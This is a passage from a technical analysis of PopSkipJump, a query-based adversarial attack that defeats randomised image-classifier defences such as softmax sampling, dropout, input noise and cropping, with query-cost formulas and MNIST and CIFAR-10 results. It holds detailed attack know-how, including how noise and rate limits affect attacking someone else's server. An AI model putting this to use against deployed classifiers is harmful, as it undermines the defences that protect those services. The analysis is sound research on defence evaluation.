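Researchers have studied this kind of search since at least 1974, when Burnashev and Zigangirov, in *An Interval Estimation Problem for Controlled Observations*, studied how to locate an unknown number between 0 and 1 when the probability of each measurement result depends only on which side of the measured point the number lies. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2025), in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, suspect that computer scientists long overlooked this work because it was available only in Russian, and note that others later rediscovered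 much of it.

Information theory sets a minimum number of queries. Finding one of n positions takes log₂ n bits of information. If each answer is wrong with a constant probability r, it carries at most 1 − H(r) bits, where

H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r).

This comes to 0.71 bits per answer at r = 5% and 0.53 at r = 10%. Without noise, HopSkipJump's search on MNIST takes 15 queries, enough to single out one of 32,768 positions. Getting the same 15 bits takes at least about 21 queries at an error rate of 5% and 28 at 10%.

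A search also has to guard against unlucky runs of wrong answers. For constant error rates, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) gives a formula for the number of queries that is both necessary and sufficient as n grows large. For every n, an algorithm by Dereniowski and colleagues needs at most (log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + 3)/(1 − H(r)) queries on average, if the target is equally likely to be anywhere and the search may fail with probability δ.

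The table applies these results to 32,768 positions. Except in the second column, the failure probability is at most 1%. The last column is for an ordinary binary search that takes the same number of votes at each of its 15 points.

| Error rate r | Information minimum | Gu and Xu, for large n | Dereniowski and colleagues | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 24 | 35 | 105 |
| 10% | 28 | 33 | 46 | 165 |
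| 20% | 54 | 64 | 89 | 345 |

Voting wastes queries because it makes each of the 15 decisions almost certain before moving on. A Bayesian search can act on a weak majority and return to the same point if later answers contradict it. Stopping each vote as soon as its outcome is settled would save some of the extra queries, bringing the average to about 63 queries at 5% and 100 at 10%.

These results all assume a constant error rate, which is roughly what label flips produce. Softmax sampling and input noise produce more errors close to the boundary. *Noisy binary search and its applications* (Karp and Kleinberg, 2007) studies a problem closer to this case. Given a row of coins, each at least as likely to land heads as the one before, the task is to find where the chance of heads crosses a target value such as one half. One of the paper's examples is ranking a new tennis player through matches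 against ranked players.

Coins near the crossing point are hard to tell apart, so Karp and Kleinberg accepted any answer within a margin m of the target probability. They proved that the number of flips needed is proportional to (log n)/m², so halving the margin quadruples the number. Repeating each query enough times to be safe multiplies the flips by a further factor of log log n, which they showed is avoidable.

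That factor grows so slowly that avoiding it may not help in practice. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, estimated that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms would beat plain repetition only if n exceeded about 10 to the power of 100 billion. In a test with 1,000 coins, Karp and Kleinberg's other algorithm needed over 2.9 million flips, while every other method tested needed fewer than 6,000.

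Gretta and Price's algorithm usually flips the coin at the median of the current probabilities, then multiplies the probabilities on one side by 1 + 2m and those on the other by 1 − 2m. With an error rate of 10%, m is 0.4, so the factors are 1.8 and 0.2, the same nine-to-one ratio as in the small example. The algorithm needed fewer flips than plain repetition for more than about 1,000 coins, and 2.3 times fewer for a billion.

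PopSkipJump has no such guarantee. Its grids have only 101 and 301 positions, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues don't prove a limit on how many queries the search may take. Its updates are also correct only if the sigmoid model is correct. Gretta and Price assume only that the probability never falls along the line, so their method would also work with a lopsided or uneven curve. Neither assumption holds if the line crosses the boundary several times.

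### Why shallow slopes are harder

When the slope is shallow, many points on the line are so close to the boundary that their labels are nearly random. Suppose s is 10 and the noise floor is zero, so most of the rise takes up a tenth of the line. A point 0.05 from the boundary gets the wrong label 12% of the time, and each answer gives up to 0.47 bits about which side the point is on. At 0.01, the error rate is 40% and an answer gives up to 0.028 bits. At 0.001, the error rate is 49% and the attacker needs about 3,500 answers to gain one bit.

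Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, point out that this breaks the original Bayesian search's assumption that answers are right with a fixed probability above one half. Their version keeps querying each point until a statistical test determines which way the target lies, which takes more queries closer to the target.

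The error in the estimate of z shrinks exponentially with the number of queries if the error rate is constant, but with a finite slope, even N well-placed queries leave a typical error of about 1/(2s√N). For s = 10, an error of 1% of the line takes 25 queries. Reaching HopSkipJump's published threshold on MNIST, 1/21,952 of the line, would take about 1.2 million queries for a single search.

PopSkipJump is not designed to reach that threshold. Its grid spacing on MNIST is 1% of the line, which is precise enough because it also places its test points much further from the boundary point than HopSkipJump does. On CIFAR-10 the spacing is a third of 1%, and the same calculation gives about 225 queries for s = 10.

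The search also needs less precision when the slope is shallow. On a deterministic classifier, it has to end close enough to the boundary for some test points to fall on the other side, or they all get the same label. When the labels change gradually over a stretch of length 1/s, test points anywhere in that stretch still give information about the direction of the boundary, so an error of up to about 1/s is acceptable. The stopping rule accounts for this because it measures the benefit of extra precision only by the queries it would save.

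### Steps that the attack no longer tests

HopSkipJump tests each new point with a single query and halves the step if the point is not adversarial. When answers are noisy, a reliable test could take many queries, so PopSkipJump takes the full step without testing the new point. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that this is safe because the next search can locate the boundary even if the boundary lies beyond the new point, and because the attack only needs a good direction from the original image, not a point certain to be adversarial.

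The search works best if it can query both sides of the boundary, but after a few iterations the new image tends to be very close to it. Suppose the line from the original already meets the boundary at a right angle. At the 25th iteration on CIFAR-10, the step is a fifth of the distance from the original, and 500 noise-free labels give an estimate about 72 degrees from the true normal. The step is therefore mostly sideways and moves the image into the adversarial region by only about 6% of that distance. The boundary is then 94% of the way from the original to the new image, which leaves very little room for queries on the adversarial side.

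PopSkipJump therefore extends the line past the new image, to 1.5 times its length. In this example, the boundary is then 63% of the way from the original image to the new end of the line. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that the wider interval performed much better, but give no figures. It probably also makes the untested steps safer. The published grid contains only positions inside the interval, so if a step fails to cross the boundary, the search can place the boundary correctly only if it lies within the added half-length.

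### Computing time

The search uses few queries but a lot of computation. To choose one query on MNIST, the attacker sums over 6,262 combinations for each of 101 positions, or about 630,000 terms. On CIFAR-10, the total is 5.6 million. The queries also have to run one after another, because each depends on the previous answer.

Estimating the normal takes at least 100 times as many queries as the search, but these queries are independent of one another, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues sent them to the network in batches of 256. The estimation then took less time than the search. At high noise levels, an attack may need a million queries and could take a minute per image on MNIST and a few minutes on CIFAR-10, using a single graphics card.

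PopSkipJump also tested two ways to speed up the search on 20 images. The first made five queries after each calculation instead of one, which took less time but more search queries. The second started each search with a narrower range of slopes and positions, centred on the previous estimates, because these estimates change less and less as the attack goes on. This saved both time and search queries. Neither change noticeably affected the border distance or the total number of queries.

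When attacking somebody else's server, the limit on requests matters more than having to make the search queries one at a time. If the search accounts for 1% of a million queries and each reply takes 0.2 seconds, its 10,000 queries take about half an hour in sequence. Under the Google Cloud limit, the whole attack takes nine hours.

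## How the number of queries grows with the noise

PopSkipJump uses nearly all of its queries to estimate the boundary normal, so the number of queries that noise adds depends mostly on how many labels a good estimate needs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived a formula for the number of labels. At each iteration, PopSkipJump puts the boundary position, slope and noise floor from the Bayesian search into the formula, and makes just enough queries to match the accuracy that HopSkipJump would have without noise.

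### How accurate the estimate is

The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true normals measures the accuracy of the estimate. It is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a direction parallel to the boundary.

HopSkipJump places its test points at a fixed distance, called the sampling radius, from the boundary point. PopSkipJump shifts each of the d pixel values by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation b, equal to the sampling radius divided by √d. With thousands of pixel values, the total length of the shift is almost always close to the sampling radius, so the change makes no practical difference. It does simplify the mathematics, because b is also the typical distance that a test point moves towards or away from the boundary. Except when describing changes to pixel values, this section gives b and other lengths as fractions of the current distance to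 the original image.

Suppose that the boundary is flat around the boundary point. The attacker divides each shift by b, multiplies it by its label (+1 if adversarial, −1 if not) and averages the results over n queries. Along the true normal, the average settles near some number α. In the other d − 1 directions, the shifts have nothing to do with the label, so multiplying by it only changes the signs of unrelated random numbers. They average out to about 1/√n in each direction, which adds up to a sideways length of about √((d − 1)/n). The whole average therefore has length √(α² + (d − 1)/n), and dividing α by this length gives

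expected cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/(nα²)).

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the cosine converges to this value as n and d grow in a fixed proportion. For a deterministic classifier, α² is 2/π, or about 0.64. With 100 labels on CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, the cosine is 0.14, which corresponds to the 82-degree angle mentioned earlier.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, reached almost the same result for a related attack, Sign-OPT. Their version also adds up random directions with signs taken from the labels, but makes the directions mutually perpendicular. For q queries, they find an expected squared cosine of (2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d. With 200 queries on CIFAR-10, this corresponds to a cosine of 0.204, compared with 0.200 from the formula by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

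A score-based attacker does only slightly better. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) approximates the expected cosine for such an attacker as √(q/(d + q − 1)), which is the same formula with α = 1. Without noise, an attacker who sees only labels therefore needs π/2 (about 1.57) times as many queries for an equally good estimate. Having to find the boundary first is probably the larger disadvantage for this attacker.

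Solving the formula for n gives the number of queries needed to reach a cosine C:

n ≈ C²/(1 − C²) × (d − 1)/α².

PopSkipJump sets C to the cosine that HopSkipJump's usual batch of 100√t labels would reach on a deterministic classifier. If both attacks start exactly on the boundary, the factors that contain C and d cancel, and noise multiplies the batch by

2/(πα²).

So for a given α, noise raises the cost by the same factor whatever the size of the image.

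### Wrong answers at a constant rate

α measures how much signal each answer carries. On a sharp boundary without noise, every label matches the side that the test point is on, and α is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, √(2/π) or 0.80. If a share ε of the answers are wrong, those answers count against the true direction instead of for it. This leaves α = (1 − 2ε)√(2/π), so the number of queries grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

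| Noise floor ε | Signal left, 1 − 2ε | Growth in queries | Queries in place of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.23 | 123 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.56 | 156 |
| 25% | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 45% | 10% | 100 | 10,000 |

A defender gains very little from this kind of noise at tolerable levels. To make the estimate take 100 times as many queries, the classifier would have to give every user the wrong answer 45% of the time. Once the search can handle noise, the 5% rate of random labels that made HopSkipJump fail increases the number of queries needed for the estimate by at most about a quarter.

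In an untargeted attack on a ten-class classifier, most flips on the adversarial side do no harm, so a flip rate of 5% should increase the number of queries by only about 12%. PopSkipJump's total on MNIST rose by 25%, probably because its search can represent such noise only as a floor of 10%, for which the formula gives an increase of 56%.

The same law appears in one-bit compressed sensing, which tries to recover an unknown direction from yes-or-no answers about which side of it a random vector lies on. *One-Bit Compressed Sensing via One-Shot Hard Thresholding* (2020) derives the same signal, √(2/π)(1 − 2p), when each answer flips with probability p, and the same 1/(1 − 2p)² growth in the number of answers needed. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) traces the case of random flips to 1999 research on learning from noisy labels.

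Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, proved that if only k of the d components of the unknown direction matter, the number of answers needed to estimate it grows as k × log(d/k) instead of d, even when each answer is wrong with a probability of nearly one half. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (2020) builds on the same theory to estimate gradients from comparisons. An attacker might therefore need far fewer queries if the boundary normal depends mainly on a few hundred pixel values. Noise would still multiply the number of queries by 1/(1 − 2ε)², but that number would be smaller to begin with.

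### Answers that change gradually

To calculate α for softmax sampling and input noise, whose errors cluster near the boundary, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replace the S-shaped probability curve with a straight ramp of the same central slope s. At a distance m from the boundary, the right answer then has a probability of 1/2 + sm, up to a maximum of 1. With no noise floor and a boundary point exactly on the boundary,

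α = 2sb × P(|Z| < 1/(2sb)),

where Z is a standard normal variable and the last factor is the share of test points that land on the ramp. If the ramp is much wider than b, nearly all of them do, and α is about 2sb. The number of queries then grows by a factor of 0.16/(sb)².

| sb | Right answers at distance b | Growth with the ramp | Growth with the S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98–100% | 1.09 | 1.20 |
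| 0.1 | 60% | 16 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The ramp slightly underestimates the number of queries, but the difference is small compared with the growth. A noise floor multiplies the number further. With sb = 0.1 and ε = 25%, for example, the attacker needs about 64 times as many queries.

For softmax sampling, the slope is inversely proportional to the temperature T. Once the slope is shallow, doubling the temperature therefore quadruples the number of queries. This kind of noise can force the attacker to make far more queries than label flips do, and accuracy on clean images need not fall much, since most of them lie well away from the boundary.

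Gaussian input noise gives an even simpler result. If the boundary is flat, the label depends on the sum of the attacker's shift and the defender's noise along the normal. The growth is then exactly

1 + (σ/b)²,

with both σ and b in pixel values. If the defender's noise is ten times as large as the attacker's shifts, the attacker needs 101 times as many queries. Qin and colleagues also found a dependence on the square of the noise ratio, but only in an upper bound for score-based attacks. The formula here gives the expected cost of one particular estimate, although another attack could still do better.

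PopSkipJump measures the slope along the search line and uses it as the slope along the normal. The two slopes are equal only when the line meets the boundary at a right angle. If the line is 60 degrees away from the normal, the measured slope is half the true one, and when the slope is shallow, the formula gives four times as many queries as necessary. PopSkipJump may therefore use more queries than it needs in early iterations, but the angle should shrink as the attack converges.

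### Larger test steps

The attacker cannot change s but can choose the sampling radius b. On a shallow slope, the number of queries falls with the square of b, so increasing b saves more queries than any other change to the estimate.

On MNIST, HopSkipJump's published radius is 1/784 of the distance to the original image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues raised it to 0.28 of the distance, 220 times as large. This increases b from 1/21,952 to 1/100. The table shows the factor by which noise multiplies the number of queries at each radius.

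| Slope s | Radius 1/784 | Radius 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 767,000 | 16 |
| 100 | 7,700 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 77 | 1.00 |

At a slope of 10, a batch that takes 100 labels without noise takes 77 million at the old radius and 1,600 at the new, larger one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues put the typical slope of deep networks at about 1, although their search covers only slopes of 10 and above. At a slope of 1, the batch would take 160,000 labels even at the larger radius.

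On CIFAR-10, their appendix lists a radius of 0.185 of the distance, 570 times the published one. (The formula in their main text, √d/100, would give 0.55.) Against input noise of σ = 0.01, at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the original, the difference is just as large:

| Sampling radius | b in pixel values | Growth in queries |
|---|---|---|
| Published HopSkipJump | 0.000006 | 2.9 million |
| 1% of the distance | 0.00018 | 3,100 |
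| PopSkipJump | 0.0033 | 10 |

Much of the protection measured for Small Noise Defense and Random Noise Defense may therefore have come from HopSkipJump's unadjusted radius. But the factor of 10 rises as the adversarial image gets closer to the original, because the radius shrinks with that distance. At a distance of 0.2, the same noise multiplies the queries by about 225, so the last improvements to the image take the most queries.

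With PopSkipJump's radius, the attacker can also save test points as ordinary image files, because shifts of around 0.0033 mostly survive the rounding.

A larger radius also makes an inaccurate search less harmful. If the search ends at a distance Δ from a sharp boundary, α is multiplied by e^(−(Δ/b)²/2) and the number of queries by e^((Δ/b)²), which is 2.7 when Δ is b, 55 when it is 2b, and 8,100 when it is 3b. On MNIST, an error of 1/22,000 of the distance is enough to multiply the number of queries by 2.7 with the published radius, compared with 1/100 of the distance with the larger one.

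(Simon-Gabriel and colleagues write β both for b and for the sampling radius as a fraction of the distance. Their printed formula for this case contains βΔ, but their own appendix implies Δ/β.)

PopSkipJump also omits HopSkipJump's step of subtracting the average label. At an error of three times b on a sharp boundary, nearly all labels are the same, so subtracting their average would remove most of the sideways noise and lower the growth factor from 8,100 to about 44. Position matters much less on a shallow slope. With s = 10 and b = 0.01, the same error raises the number of queries by only 5% under the ramp, or by a factor of about 1.9 under the S-curve.

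### What limits the radius

The attacker cannot increase the radius indefinitely because real boundaries curve. If the boundary bends like a sphere of radius R, then at a sideways distance δ from the boundary point it lies about δ²/(2R) from the flat approximation. Test points move only about δ/√d along the normal, so curvature starts to dominate when δ exceeds 2R/√d. With PopSkipJump's settings, this happens if R is less than about four times the distance to the original image on MNIST, or five times on CIFAR-10.

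*QEBA* (2020) proves a similar limit for a deterministic classifier and perpendicular test directions. For PopSkipJump's radius on CIFAR-10, the bound guarantees at least 75% of the cosine that a flat boundary would give if R is at least ten times the distance. If R may be as small as five times the distance, the guarantee drops to 18%. The theorem by Chen and colleagues guarantees nothing at this radius unless R exceeds about 600 times the distance.

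Both theorems describe worst cases, and on real networks the attack seems to tolerate a wider range of radii. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on deterministic networks with radii from 1/d of the distance up to the whole distance, and increased the search threshold in proportion. The attack performed about equally well over most of this range. They then chose one of the largest radii that did not noticeably change the results.

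Chen and colleagues had found in their test that their much smaller radius gave the best estimates of the normal. The two results are compatible if a somewhat worse estimate makes the final image only slightly worse. The best radius could also differ for larger images, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested only MNIST and CIFAR-10. They leave for future work a method for choosing the radius from the boundary's measured curvature.

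The formula also assumes that the probabilities follow the same curve everywhere the test points land. With a radius of 0.28, a test point moves only about 1% of the distance along the normal but 28% sideways, so it might get close to a third class or to a stretch of boundary where the slope is different. The search cannot detect either case because it measures the curve along a single line.

### New directions instead of repeated ones

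An attacker who faces noisy labels can either test more directions or repeat each query and take a majority vote. Suppose each label is right with probability 1/2 + e, where e is small. A majority of three is then right with probability of about 1/2 + 1.5e, which makes the signal per direction 1.5 times as strong. The number of directions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the signal, so it falls by a factor of 2.25. But each direction now takes three queries instead of one, so the total number of queries rises by a factor of 3/2.25, or about 1.33.

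| Votes per direction | Total queries compared with new directions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.42 |
| 9 | 1.49 |
| Many, with labels still weak | 1.57 |

The limit is again π/2. Voting loses information because it counts a nine-to-nothing result the same as a five-to-four one. *Asymptotic Parameter Tracking Performance with Measurement Data of 1-bit Resolution* (2014) describes the equivalent loss as a long-standing result in signal processing, where reducing a weak signal to a single bit keeps 2/π of the performance. An attacker who repeated each query but added up all the answers would avoid almost all of this loss, but would still gain nothing over testing new directions.

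Voting does worse when the labels are reliable. On a sharp boundary with a noise floor of 5%, taking three votes per direction uses 2.5 times as many queries as spending each query on a new direction, and without noise it uses exactly three times as many.

In other settings, new examples are not always better than repeated ones. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) studies how to spend money on human labels for training a classifier, and finds that labelling many examples once is better only if the workers are good enough. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added artificial noise to MNIST labels and found that repeating labels became more important as the noise increased. The difference is probably because a network can learn wrong labels, whereas wrong labels mostly cancel out in the attacker's average.

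### Measured against HopSkipJump with voting

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared PopSkipJump with a version of HopSkipJump that repeats every query r times, using softmax sampling at temperatures between 0 and 0.5. At each temperature, they ran PopSkipJump for 32 iterations and recorded its median border distance. They then raised r until HopSkipJump reached the same distance, and divided HopSkipJump's total number of queries by PopSkipJump's.

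HopSkipJump with voting needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give no exact ratios, but plot them on logarithmic axes marked from 10 to 100,000 for MNIST and from 10 to 10 million for CIFAR-10. The gap was large even at very low temperatures, which surprised them until they traced it to HopSkipJump's small sampling radius. HopSkipJump improved dramatically with a larger radius, but PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries.

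The formula accounts for the effect of the radius. On a shallow slope, a radius 220 times as large reduces the number of queries by a factor of about 48,000, and one 570 times as large reduces it by a factor of about 320,000. The remaining gap is harder to explain, since voting should need only 1.57 times as many queries when labels are weak.

A likely reason is that HopSkipJump with voting keeps the number of directions fixed, so it can improve the estimate only by making each label more reliable. Labels of points close to the boundary stay uncertain even after many votes. For an sb of 0.1 and 100 directions, the table shows how many queries the attacker needs to match an estimate from a given number of noise-free labels.

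| As good as | 100 directions with voting | New directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 noise-free labels | 2,500 | 800 | 3 |
| 90 noise-free labels | 22,500 | 1,430 | 16 |
| 99 noise-free labels | 247,500 | 1,580 | 160 |

Voting needs a very large number of queries as the attacker tries to match the noise-free estimate exactly. The binary search increases that number further, because its last few steps need many votes and the attack then uses the same number of votes at every other point. An attacker could avoid many of these queries by voting only during the search and testing more directions for the estimate. The comparison did not include such an attack, so the measured ratios probably overstate how much of PopSkipJump's advantage comes from the Bayesian search.

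### Whether the exact number matters

In an appendix, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that their formula is "not essential" to PopSkipJump's success or efficiency. They ran HopSkipJump on deterministic classifiers and multiplied the usual batch size by factors from 1 to 5. Larger batches made each iteration more effective, but the results were about equal for the same total number of queries.

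That seems right for errors of up to a factor of five, so the difference between the ramp and the S-curve, or an error of up to about a factor of two in the measured slope, should matter little. A few accurate steps seem to bring the image about as close to the original as many rough ones.

The experiment does not cover batches that are far too small. With sb = 0.01, a batch of 100 noisy labels carries about as much information as 0.06 of a noise-free label, so the step is almost random. An attacker could replace the formula with a simple rule, such as multiplying the batch size by 1,000 whenever labels near the boundary look like coin tosses. But the batches would still need to contain roughly the number of labels required at that noise level.

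## What PopSkipJump found when run against randomised defences

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that randomised defences add "almost no extra robustness" against decision-based attacks. PopSkipJump found adversarial images about as close to the originals as those HopSkipJump finds on the same network without a defence. However, most of the defences tested were weak, and at high noise levels the attack could need a million queries for one image.

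### The networks and the noise

The tests used 500 images from MNIST and 500 from CIFAR-10. The MNIST classifier was a small convolutional network with about 22,000 weights, and the CIFAR-10 classifier was DenseNet-121, a standard 121-layer network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues added each kind of randomness to the same trained network, so any difference between the results comes from the randomness, not training. The table lists the settings.

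| Randomness | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax sampling, temperature T | 0.2, 0.5, 0.67, 1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.67, 1 |
| Dropout rate | 10%, 30%, 50% | 1%, 2%, 3% |
| Gaussian input noise σ | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 | 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 |
| Crop size in pixels | 27, 26 or 25 out of 28 | 31 or 30 out of 32 |

(One plot gives the CIFAR-10 dropout rates as 10%, 20% and 30%, but three others give 3% as the highest.)

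The crops are especially mild because a 30-pixel crop fits into a 32-pixel image in only nine positions. The resizing defence by Xie and colleagues had 12,528 arrangements. Each defence also returned the label from a single random draw. Guo and colleagues had averaged over 30 crops, and the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues returns the majority label over many noisy copies, so the PopSkipJump tests used simplified versions of both defences.

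### Measuring the distance to the boundary

PopSkipJump returns its best estimate of a boundary point, which may lie slightly on the wrong side. Measuring the distance from the original image to that point would favour attacks that stop too early. The border distance avoids this by measuring from the original image to the boundary, along the line through the returned image.

Suppose the original is at (0, 0) and the classifier mislabels everything above height 1. One attack returns (0.3, 0.9), which is not adversarial, and another returns (0.6, 1.8), which is adversarial but farther away than it needs to be. Both points lie on the same line from the original, which crosses the boundary at (0.33, 1). Border distance depends only on the direction from the original, so both attacks get 1.05.

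Finding the crossing point requires the classifier's true probabilities, which a real attacker does not have. The attacker also has to go past the boundary to get a wrong label reliably. For a 90% chance under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, the extra distance is 0.013 if the boundary is straight, which is small compared with the distance of 0.13 that HopSkipJump reached on CIFAR-10 in tests by Chen and colleagues. Under softmax sampling, the extra distance can be much larger, at more than half the length of the search line for a slope of 1. An attacker who gets a single attempt needs this extra distance, but one who can submit the same image several times may not.

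For softmax sampling, the network computes the true probabilities directly. For dropout, input noise and cropping, they are averages over the random draws, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues do not say how they obtained these averages. If they measured distances to the undefended network's boundary, the results would show that the attack can find that boundary through the noise, but not whether the noise had moved it. Their definition uses the randomised classifier's probabilities, so the rest of this discussion assumes that they used those.

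PopSkipJump favours border distance over adversarial accuracy, its term for robust accuracy at a given size of change. Consider two classifiers with the same boundary at a distance of 1 from the original image, one deterministic and one using softmax sampling with a slope of 2 per unit of distance. If an attacker submits an image 0.05 beyond the boundary to both, the deterministic classifier always gets it wrong, while the randomised one gets it right 40% of the time. This looks like a large gain in robustness, even though the most likely label is wrong in both cases.

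Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that a fair measure should give a probabilistic classifier and its majority-vote version the same score, as border distance does. They also plotted adversarial accuracy, which does not meet this standard, and the curves for different noise levels started at different heights even when the permitted change was zero. At each noise level above zero, accuracy was far lower under PopSkipJump than under HopSkipJump. Without noise, the two attacks gave the same curve.

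### Random label flips

The simplest experiment replaced a fixed share of the MNIST network's answers with other labels chosen at random. HopSkipJump's median border distance rose from 0.006 with no answers replaced to 0.022 with 5% replaced and 0.036 with 10%, while PopSkipJump's stayed at 0.006. The appendix prints these distances multiplied by 100 and with more digits. The table converts them back to the scale used here and adds the median number of queries.

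| Attack | Distance, 0% flips | 5% | 10% | Queries, 0% flips | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 0.0060 | 0.0063 | 0.0065 | 14,270 | 17,856 | 17,931 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.0061 | 0.0216 | 0.0367 | 12,844 | 13,333 | 13,108 |
| HopSkipJump, 3 votes | 0.0059 | 0.0075 | 0.0132 | 38,532 | 42,009 | 40,813 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.0046 | 0.1558 | 0.1584 | 27,560 | 27,561 | 27,551 |
| Boundary Attack, 3 votes | 0.0049 | 0.1560 | 0.1590 | 82,665 | 82,716 | 82,677 |

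PopSkipJump's distance grew by 8% at the highest flip rate, which is small compared with the variation between images. Even without noise, it used 11% more queries than HopSkipJump, and flips added about another 25%. HopSkipJump's query count hardly changed because the attack does not detect noise and so does not make more queries in response.

Taking a majority vote over three queries at each point almost restored HopSkipJump's performance when 5% of labels were flipped, with its distance 27% above the noise-free value. When 10% were flipped, its distance was more than twice the noise-free value. In both cases, HopSkipJump used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump.

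Without noise, the Boundary Attack came closest to the original image, using about twice as many queries as PopSkipJump. With 5% flips, its distance was 34 times as large, and voting made no difference even though three votes make wrong decisions much rarer. This is probably because one wrongly accepted image leaves the attack on the original's side of the boundary, where it then rejects almost every further move. With voting, this should still happen within the first few hundred decisions, before the Boundary Attack has made much progress. More votes might delay the mistake long enough to help, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tried only three.

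The experiment is a good test of the attacks but not of a defence, because label flips at these rates do not move the decision boundary. It also covered only MNIST.

### Softmax sampling, dropout, input noise and cropping

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran PopSkipJump for 32 iterations against each of the other four kinds of randomness. At the strongest setting of each, the median border distance fell along almost the same curve, which was close to HopSkipJump's curve on the undefended network. Under the same kinds of randomness, HopSkipJump ended much further from the original, even at low noise levels. The results appear only as plots, on a different scale from the table of label flips, so the distances in the two experiments are not directly comparable.

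For softmax sampling, which leaves the boundary exactly where it was, the similar curves show only that the attack still works when labels become gradually less certain near the boundary. For the other three kinds of randomness, the curves also help show whether the defence moved the boundary. A short border distance is strong evidence that the boundary is still close, because the attack found an actual point where the adversarial class is as likely as the true one. A long distance would have been much weaker evidence that the boundary was far away, since a better attack might have found a closer point.

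Under these settings, dropout, input noise and cropping do not seem to have moved the boundary noticeably further away. For input noise, a rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the adversarial region is a ball of radius 10 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Gaussian noise tends to push points near the edge of the ball outwards, so the region where the majority vote is adversarial is a slightly smaller ball. The boundary moves inward by about σ²d/(2R), where d is the number of dimensions and R is the original radius. For σ = 0.005 this is only 0.004, compared with a typical adversarial distance of around 0.13.

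However, the boundary's retreat grows with the square of the noise, so at σ = 0.05 it would be about 0.4, three times the typical distance. Real boundaries are not balls, and where the original class's region bulges outward, noise would bring the boundary closer instead. Still, the calculation shows that a result at σ = 0.005 is weak evidence about what happens at σ = 0.05.

The number of queries varied much more than the distance. As the noise fell, PopSkipJump's query count approached HopSkipJump's. At high noise levels, an attack may need a million queries, about 70 times the noise-free total on MNIST. Judging by the axes of the plots, the million-query figure applies to softmax sampling on MNIST, while attacks on Gaussian input noise took fewer than 100,000 queries on either dataset.

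### Compared with white-box attacks

PopSkipJump could match HopSkipJump even if both missed much closer adversarial images, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also compared PopSkipJump with attacks that have access to the network's weights. They used 100 MNIST images, 50 CIFAR-10 images and softmax sampling at temperatures up to 1. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD) with 50 steps and a 2019 white-box attack by Brendel and colleagues. They also built a version of PopSkipJump that uses the true boundary normal instead of estimating it.

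PopSkipJump's adversarial images were about as close to the original as those from the white-box attacks, even at high temperatures. The comparison favours the white-box attacks, because they could compute gradients from the exact probabilities and did not have to deal with random labels. The version of PopSkipJump that used the true normal did about as well as the ordinary version, so errors in estimating the normal do not seem to make the final image much worse if the attacker can make enough queries.

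Softmax sampling does not move the boundary, so this was in effect a comparison on the undefended networks. It supports the claim that PopSkipJump is a strong attack, but adds no evidence about the boundary under dropout, input noise or cropping. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could not use exact gradients for those defences, but they could have made a useful comparison with expectation over transformation (EOT), checking each resulting image by majority vote.

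### How far the conclusion reaches

The claim of "almost no extra robustness" is based on comparing distances after the same number of iterations. PopSkipJump adds queries at each iteration to make up for the noise, so it should produce similar distances if it works. The comparison leaves out how many more queries the attacker needs, which is the better measure of the attacker's effort.

Without noise, estimating the normal over 32 iterations takes about 12,300 labels. The same number would cover only 12 iterations if noise made every batch four times larger, four iterations if it made them 16 times larger, and one if it made them 70 times larger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also plot distance against queries, and those plots show the delay, but they leave it out of their summary. For a defender who can limit queries, the delay may be the main benefit of randomness.

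The weakness of the defences tested is at least as important. The strongest input noise that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 was σ = 0.005, compared with the 0.01 that Byun and colleagues had proposed and the 0.02 in the main tests by Qin and colleagues. In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) later attacked the same type of network with PopSkipJump under a fixed query budget. Of the noise levels they report in detail, σ = 0.05, ten times the strongest that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, gave the highest robust accuracy. It also lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 82%. Many services could not accept that loss, but those that could would have a defence that the 2021 experiments did not test.

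The experiments do not test randomised smoothing as a certified defence, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite Cohen and colleagues as the source of their input noise. The experiments show only that a single answer under very weak noise gives little protection.

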